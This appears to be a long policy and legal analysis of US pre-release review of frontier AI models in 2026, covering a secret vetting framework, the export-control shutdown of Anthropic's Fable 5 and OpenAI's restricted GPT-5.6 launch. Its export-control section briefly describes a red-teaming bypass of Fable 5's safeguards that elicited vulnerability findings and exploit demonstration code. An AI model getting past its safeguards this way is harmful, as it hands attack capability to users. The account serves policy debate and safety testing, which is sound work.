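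Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other developers on the plan while the order was still being prepared.

Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a developer that would have spent the month on its own final tests and then released the model to a small group first anyway. It is less plausible for a developer that had planned to launch directly to the public, since giving partners access first would add a further delay.

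### The framework that nobody published

The order only told officials to design a framework. The details were to go into a separate document, due by 1 August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use it.

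OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed an earlier draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies as attendees, and SiliconANGLE adds Google.

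It is doubtful whether the text was finished. A day after the White House called the framework complete, Forlini described what the companies had reviewed as the "current draft". More than a week later, Campus Technology reported that officials were still finalising the roles of NIST and CISA.

Only a few of its terms have become public:

- **Open models are exempt.** Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported this the day after the meeting. The exemption has no basis in the text of the order, which does not distinguish open from closed models, so officials could remove it without a new order. It also leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, because nobody can recall published weights.
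- **Companies may go on with A/B testing during development.** In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. The three companies that commented on the draft asked for freedom from government interference here, and the White House agreed.
- **Any link to federal money is unconfirmed.** The administration has not said publicly whether a developer that stays out could lose federal funding or contracts. For the question of gatekeeping this is the most important gap.

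At the August meeting, officials told the companies that the framework would stay private and that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Semafor found people in the industry worried that companies that weren't at the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (quoted by Forlini). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

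The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The officials and bodies around the framework kept changing. On 29 September the White House presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with the industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account cited in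 Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### The request about Britain's testers

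Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company announced that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

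A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This matches the sequence in clause 3(b)(ii), if Britain's institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners". But the official also described American review as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The order covers only models above the hacking threshold, and on the day Trump signed it, the White House science office posted that the government was not conducting oversight of all new models. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the policy had expanded since June or the official was speaking loosely.

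On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without going against it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and added that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. The request to deny a foreign government's testers early access to the newest American models had therefore been in place for at least two and a half weeks with no published legal basis, and Anthropic at least appears to have complied.

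### Does the order forbid an approval agency?

Critics worried that the review could become an "FDA for AI", a body that approves models as the FDA approves medicines. Sacks replied on the day of the signing that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime" (quoted by NewsBusters). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, encourages the same reading because its paraphrase of clause 3(c) omits the words "in this section".

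Sacks is right that the order sets up no approval agency, but he overstates the clause when he calls it a prohibition, since declining to authorise something is not the same as forbidding it. Nothing in the text supports his assurance that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for small updates to existing ones. Clause 3(a) sets a threshold, and if that threshold is fixed, a slightly better successor to a model that passed it will pass too. The NSA could define the threshold to exclude small updates, but developers couldn't check this because the benchmark is classified.

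A letter to Trump of 9 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), gives the opposite reading. Its 28 signatories range from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They write that the framework will give the government first access to new models and that "there rests the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". They ask the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that it may need to withhold some parts for national security. They also object that sharing the text only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories.

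The signatories were asking for a document that had not been published, so their claim can't rest on its wording. It also doesn't follow from early access alone, since the developer may still be free to launch on day 31 even if the agency objects. The claim also assumes that launching against the government's wishes would be too risky for a developer. That may well be true, but the evidence for it is in how officials have treated developers, not in the order.

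Sacks is arguing about legal authority and the coalition about practical power, so he could be largely right and the coalition could be right too.

### The five questions applied to the text alone

| | Answer in the order | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Must release wait? | No. A developer that takes part gives access before a date it has set itself | How long the partners' turn lasts, and what happens if testing is unfinished after 30 days |
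| Who makes the final decision? | The developer decides on release; the NSA's director sets the threshold | What officials may do if they object to a release |
| What happens to a developer that declines? | Nothing | Whether agencies use contracts or their other legal powers against it |
| Who chooses the early users? | The developer and the government together | Who prevails when they disagree |
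| Can the decision be challenged? | There is no decision on release to challenge, and the order creates no right to sue | How a developer could contest a finding that its model is covered |

Taken by itself, the order gives the US government about as much power over release as the UK government has, plus a role in choosing the early users. That role depends on the developer's consent, because a company that disliked the government's choices could leave the scheme and draw up its own list, as Anthropic did in April.

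Clause 3(c) may still leave developers under pressure from the government. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of them, and the clause does not stop an agency from buying from another company. It also does not protect a developer from an export-licence requirement.

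## Export controls and the 2026 shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic. This law is much older than the executive order, carries criminal penalties, and lets officials decide which foreign customers may receive sensitive American products. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced it to control access to an AI model. Although the law concerns foreign recipients, its use against Fable 5 also cut off Americans.

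### How export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each category a code. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, so the same machine may need a licence for one country but not another.

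The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exporting to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as shipping it abroad. Such a release is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the company has exported the design to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

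Exporters normally work out from the published rules whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that a named item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public notice or comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

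### Encryption, chips and model weights

Encryption software was an early test of how export law handles products that people can copy for free. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code on a disk can be. Opponents challenged the controls in court in the 1990s. When the Commerce Department issued its own encryption rules, the opponents added them to the case, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

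BIS wrote a special definition of export for encryption. Putting controlled encryption software online where people abroad can download it counts as an export unless the supplier takes adequate precautions. For some products, the supplier need only check that the foreign computer's internet address does not belong to a foreign government, display a notice about export controls and make the user acknowledge it. Anthropic had no comparable standard to follow in June 2026.

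Rozenshtein notes that BIS used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those letters concerned physical goods that a manufacturer ships to a known buyer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to AI models by creating a control-list category, 4E091, for model weights. Trump's BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, saying that it had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a clause on foreign-made model weights was still in the regulations on the BIS website in April 2026, though BIS was not enforcing the category. The administration had therefore already abandoned the only list entry designed for AI models when Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5.

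### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given any subscriber the hacking abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based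 on a phone call".

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States and would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

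Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence and a statute on emerging technology, and neither fits the order easily.

The regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2021, allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines that phrase narrowly. The item must help to develop, produce, operate or maintain military equipment in support of an armed service's intelligence arm, and BIS names such bodies in ten countries. Yet Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals of every country, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. One defence of this breadth is that the regulation also covers diversion,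 and a customer in a friendly country could pass on what a model produced. Lutnick did not make that case in the order, though he referred to "diversion risks" in a second letter two weeks later.

A licence would also have been hard for Anthropic to get, because BIS reviews applications under the regulation with a presumption of denial.

The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology and lists notice to a single company as an example of such a control. But it applies to technology that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security, and that process must include a public comment period. Commerce must also consider end uses and the countries already subject to US export restrictions.

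Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had gone through the required process. Their letter also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that BIS had not needed one. He was describing how BIS issues letters, so it remains unclear whether anyone had first identified the two models under the statute.

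### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address may show that a customer is in Texas, but not that they are a French citizen. Many users also reached the models through software built by other companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business could break the rules if its internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

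Anthropic had no time to build such checks. It understood the order to take effect immediately, while *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since a global outage put more pressure on the administration than a partial one would have. But a global shutdown was also the only response that clearly avoided criminal liability.

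Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers through its API and chatbot, as long as it did not send the models themselves abroad. Commerce evidently read the letter differently, because two weeks later Lutnick wrote a second letter about permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. That permission would have been unnecessary if the first letter had not restricted access.

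### The dispute over the danger

The administration presented the order as an emergency measure against an uncooperative company. David Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said, as quoted by Rozenshtein, that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

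The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed foreign users could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This reasoning is strongest when officials do not yet know how far a weakness extends, because they cannot undo help an attacker has already received from a model.

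Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said it had seen a demonstration of a few minor flaws, all already known, and had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied generally, would halt nearly all new releases. It also said that before the launch, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

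Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the test.

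More than 100 cybersecurity leaders eventually signed an open letter agreeing with the company, according to the Atlantic Council. They also argued that the order kept American defenders from using the models to protect their own systems. Willison (2026) notes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, made the same objection after describing what the Amazon researchers had done. Some signatories may have wanted their tools back, but network defenders also have good reason to fear a real cyber weapon.

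The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and the specialists assessed what the bypass had produced, which was routine on the public evidence. The administration worried about what the bypass might lead to, because Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Anthropic replied that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unlocked only requests within that margin.

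The government has published no evidence that the bypass reached any further. When House members asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government could still be right, since strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap, but CAISI's reported assessment offers little support for an emergency.

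### Partial relief and restoration

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

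The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its customers were limited to a short list of known organisations, whereas almost anyone could subscribe to Fable 5.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But it also stopped more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8.

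Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council lists what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks proactively;
- coordinate with the government on future models;
- report malicious activity;
- keep Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, before a broad release. It would also assign staff to help government testers, set aside computing power for them and share its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work with CAISI, but Anthropic made these commitments while it needed the government's consent to sell its main product.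 They included early access, which the executive order had left voluntary.

The terms also changed how the government controlled Mythos 5. After 30 June no licence requirement applied to the model, and officials' influence over the customer list depended on Anthropic's promise. The company was still coordinating with them over which further partners could have the model.

Lutnick's public explanation went beyond the repair of one weakness. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He did not publish a test that other developers could apply to their own models.

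From 12 to 30 June, the government had gatekeeping power over Fable 5 in practice, whether or not the law allowed it. Anthropic wanted to offer the model, and officials stopped it from doing so.

### Is a model's reply an export?

Suppose a student in Brazil asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet formula. The model runs on a server in the United States, and the student receives a few lines of text. If Anthropic has exported anything, it is the model's weights, the software or the information in the reply. Otherwise it has only provided a service, and the regulations do not control services of this kind.

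The weights are the easiest part of the model to treat as controlled technology, as Rozenshtein argues, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore apply to the company's foreign staff who work with them directly, but not to the student. It might also exclude researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because a user can send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way.

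Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is weaker where a laboratory has actually copied a model's abilities. But that would justify limiting customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, which would not include the student, who sent only one.

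Treating the exchange as an export of software conflicts with BIS's past advice. In 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. When a company asked in 2014 about customers who use an application on a remote server without downloading it, BIS confirmed that this does not export the software to the user, according to the lawyer DeButts (2014). Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign customer who runs Photoshop on an American server. The customer can do everything that a downloaded copy would allow but never receives the program, and a Fable 5 subscriber is in much the same position.

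Commerce could draw support from a newer rule, in force since December 2024, that treats a software key (a code that lets someone use a program) like the program it unlocks. Officials could compare a customer's login to such a key. But a key needs a licence only if exporting the program would need one, so Commerce would still have to show that it could control the model's export.

For at least some replies, the government has a better argument based on the information they contain. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law protects controlled information whether an engineer wrote it or a model generated it. The developer would be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. The exemption for published information would not always apply, since a model can combine public facts into something new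 and send it to one person.

The Law Reform Institute tested this possibility with an expert in the State Department's separate rules on arms exports. They sent plain requests, with no attempt to evade safeguards, to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defence article. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

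If Fable 5 gave a foreign user controlled details of a radar component, Anthropic could have made an illegal export. But this reasoning depends on what each reply contains, so it doesn't cover help with a student's spreadsheet. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous replies from harmless ones. Lutnick did not try to show this, and he imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name without specifying any controlled item that their replies might help someone build.

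Congress has also acted as if the law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign access to restricted items through the cloud. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. That position suggests the bill would give BIS a new power, although legislators sometimes pass laws only to confirm existing ones. Supporters say the bill would close a loophole, and FDD Action was still campaigning for it on 25 June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), nearly two weeks after Commerce had acted as though the loophole was closed.

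Under existing rules, an ordinary reply to a foreign user is best understood as a service that export controls do not cover. But a reply that contains controlled technical information can be an export, and so can giving a foreign employee direct access to a model's weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

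Legion argued, among other things, that the models and their replies are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from sanctions. That protection appears in section 1702(b), and section 4817, which Lutnick cited in his letter, forbids Commerce to control technology described there under that section. If a court accepted that the models were informational materials, section 4817 would therefore rule out the control. Harvard Law Review nevertheless treats the protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether the Constitution also protects a model's replies is a separate question.

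### Does export control work as a release review?

An export official decides who may receive an item and where, while a release reviewer decides whether the public should have it at all. The difference is clear for chips, because the manufacturer can refuse a foreign buyer and keep selling at home. It disappeared for Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so Americans lost access too. The partial relief for Mythos 5 shows that the difference can hold when a developer has a short list of known customers. An export order is therefore most likely to become a recall for a mass-market product. If developers verified every user's nationality, the same order would leave American citizens with access.

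Export controls also require a defined item and, under the regulation Lutnick used, a defined end use. He identified the items by brand name and did not explain the end use. The Atlantic Council considers this the main reason export controls were such a poor fit, since BIS suspended the whole model instead of preventing a prohibited use. A model that helps with homework, medical research and hacking has no single end use. A release review can address this by assessing how well a model performs a dangerous task and how well its safeguards hold. Kessler's testimony implies that BIS depends on CAISI for such assessments.

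A further assumption is that the foreign customer cannot get the same thing elsewhere. BIS can lift or modify a control when comparable items are available from foreign suppliers, and section 4817 requires officials to consider both foreign development and whether a control would actually limit the technology's spread. The order achieved little if officials were concerned about the flaws described in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model could find them too. If they were instead concerned about the full ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, the order did protect something scarce, but officials then needed evidence that the bypass gave access to that ability.

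Foreign alternatives also weaken the case for a release review, but less than they weaken the case for export controls. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may still reduce harm at home for a few months while defenders repair their systems, even if a foreign rival will catch up. That argument is harder to make for export controls, because their purpose is to keep the model out of foreign hands. The Fable 5 controls also took the model away from many defenders.

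Open-weight models are the hardest case for export control. The regulations generally don't cover published software, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

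## When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

A review is voluntary if a developer can refuse it and lose only what the review would have provided. A company that turns away CAISI's testers goes without their advice on its safeguards, which is a fair consequence of refusing. If the Commerce Department then demands an export licence for the model because the company refused, officials have punished the company, even if they called the original request voluntary.

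A developer may also accept one part of a review, such as handing over a model for testing, but object to another, such as delaying the launch or letting officials pick its first customers. The review becomes compulsory once officials punish developers for refusing the tests. It becomes a gatekeeping power only if officials can also force a developer to delay the launch or accept their list of customers.

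### Where US courts draw the line

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. It also sent the lists to local police, and an officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned his copies. The Court rejected Rhode Island's argument that he had been free to ignore the notices, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It accepted that officials may consult a distributor privately if they are genuinely trying to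 help him stay within the law.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had run New York's financial regulator. It alleged that she had offered to be lenient with Lloyd's, the insurance market, over unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to shun it, but may not threaten them with government action to suppress the group's speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive. The NRA won no damages, because an appeals court found Vullo immune in 2025.

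Causation can be another obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled against them because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. Some platforms had tightened their rules before the officials contacted them.

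These cases concern freedom of speech, so they would protect an AI developer directly only if releasing a model counts as speech. They still help distinguish a request from a threat. The Rhode Island commission had no power of its own but could call on people who did, and CAISI's position is similar because it answers to the same Commerce Secretary as the export-control bureau. That alone doesn't make every CAISI request a threat, or no regulator could ask a company for anything. The company must also have some reason to connect the request with the bureau's power.

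### The argument that licensing has already arrived

Two writers from different political camps argue that developers have good reason to make that connection. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June executive order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner made the longer case for the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and argues that the steps together did. Their combined argument has five premises:

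1. Officials used a separate legal power against a developer that did not do what they wanted.
2. Other developers comply with requests because they fear the same treatment.
3. Developers wait for official clearance before a broad release.
4. Officials decide who gets a model early.
5. Nobody has published the standard that a model must meet.

The Fable 5 order supports the first premise, especially in the administration's own account. According to David Sacks, officials made a request, Anthropic refused and a penalty followed. But Anthropic had not refused a review, since US government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order is therefore better evidence of what can happen to a developer that keeps selling a model over officials' objections than of what would happen to one that declined the tests. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate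 and that another administration might have done the same.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

The second premise depends mostly on OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on social media that at the government's request the model would come out in a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". So the company and the government had wanted different kinds of launch, and the company did what the government asked.

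According to Quartz (2026), the White House's science and technology office and the National Cyber Director's office made the request jointly. Neither office can license a model. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that on Wednesday 24 June Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day, according to The Information, which described staggered launches as a "new normal" after the confrontation with Anthropic.

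Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". There were to be 20 partners at first, fewer than half the number that Anthropic had chosen for itself in April. In public, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which does not imply that the government approved each one. The memo, written for staff, is probably more accurate, though Altman also had a reason to blame someone else for a disappointing launch.

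Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI said it was accepting the limits because they offered the strongest path to broader availability. That reason is hard to understand unless OpenAI thought officials could make a broad launch slower or more difficult. The company also said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

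The timing complicates Conner's claim that fear explains OpenAI's compliance. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and that Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Much of the cooperation therefore began before 12 June. Like the platforms in *Murthy*, OpenAI was already doing some of what the government wanted, and may have had its own reasons. But it had expected at most a staggered release, not government approval of each customer or a limit of about 20 partners. Fear of Anthropic's fate could explain why OpenAI accepted those stricter terms, even if it doesn't explain why the company was already talking to officials.

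The evidence of coercion is mixed under the *Vullo* factors. Lutnick had power over OpenAI and had just used it against a rival. But no account of the talks quotes an official threatening OpenAI, and the company did not claim that it was threatened. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, wrote that OpenAI had acted "under pressure". That is probably right, but pressure alone would not amount to coercion.

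### Clearance, customer lists and missing standards

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one. Conner goes too far in writing that this formalised government approval of releases, because a phrase in a news report can't do that. If officials had only asked for a delay, withdrawing the request would also have been a green light. Still, OpenAI waited, and it apparently expected officials' concerns to count, since it had said at the limited launch that they supported a wider release "barring any concerns" in further testing.

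The main evidence for the fourth premise since the GPT-5.6 launch is CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models. One source said that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House presented as a way to find and fix software flaws, would also put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, could then no longer choose their own members.

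A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This is consistent with the text of the executive order but hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, since the choice of customers is part of a release's scope. It also conflicts with Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which authorised Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 only to organisations on an annexed list. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported on both companies' restricted launches that day. Anthropic's list came with a legal order and OpenAI's only with a request, but the result was the same for a bank hoping to get either model. CNBC's prediction about future lists is less certain because it rests on one anonymous source.

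The fifth premise comes from Ball, who writes that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval, and that officials don't seem to know what would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. The framework finished in August might contain such a standard, but the White House did not publish it. The lack of a standard makes the government's power more arbitrary. It also makes "licensing" a slightly awkward name, because someone who applies for a licence normally knows what to submit and receives a decision. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company after another, which is closer to what happened in June.

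Ball and Conner's agreement across party lines gives their argument some weight, but it isn't independent confirmation because both are interpreting the same few events. Their argument is strongest for late June and early July, when officials influenced when GPT-5.6 was released and who got it first. It is weaker as a description of a standing system, which would require developers to wait for clearance before each release.

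Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which only selected US organisations had in September, offers some evidence on whether review was compulsory in the autumn. An official told Politico that American review was the policy for every new frontier model, which made it sound like a standing practice. But a narrow release of a hacking-capable model does not prove that officials imposed it, because Anthropic had also restricted the original Mythos in April, when nobody had ordered it to. The better evidence is that the White House asked Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers, who had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic did so.

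### How an optional review can harden

Even someone who rejects Ball and Conner's account may worry that an optional review will become compulsory. Slippery slope arguments like this one have a poor reputation, because almost any policy could lead to almost anything. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh tried to separate the good ones from the bad. He argued that a clear line between the first step and the feared one is not enough to dismiss the worry, since the people who decide later may not care about the line. But a good argument must identify those people and explain why the first step would change their decision.

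One of his examples is a city that installs street cameras and promises not to keep the recordings. Keeping them would once have required an expensive new system, but it costs little once the cameras are in place, so some voters who would have rejected cameras and stored recordings together may accept the storage later. Pre-release review could become easier to extend in the same way. Once the NSA has a classified benchmark and staff who can run it, making the tests mandatory will take little more than a legal instruction.

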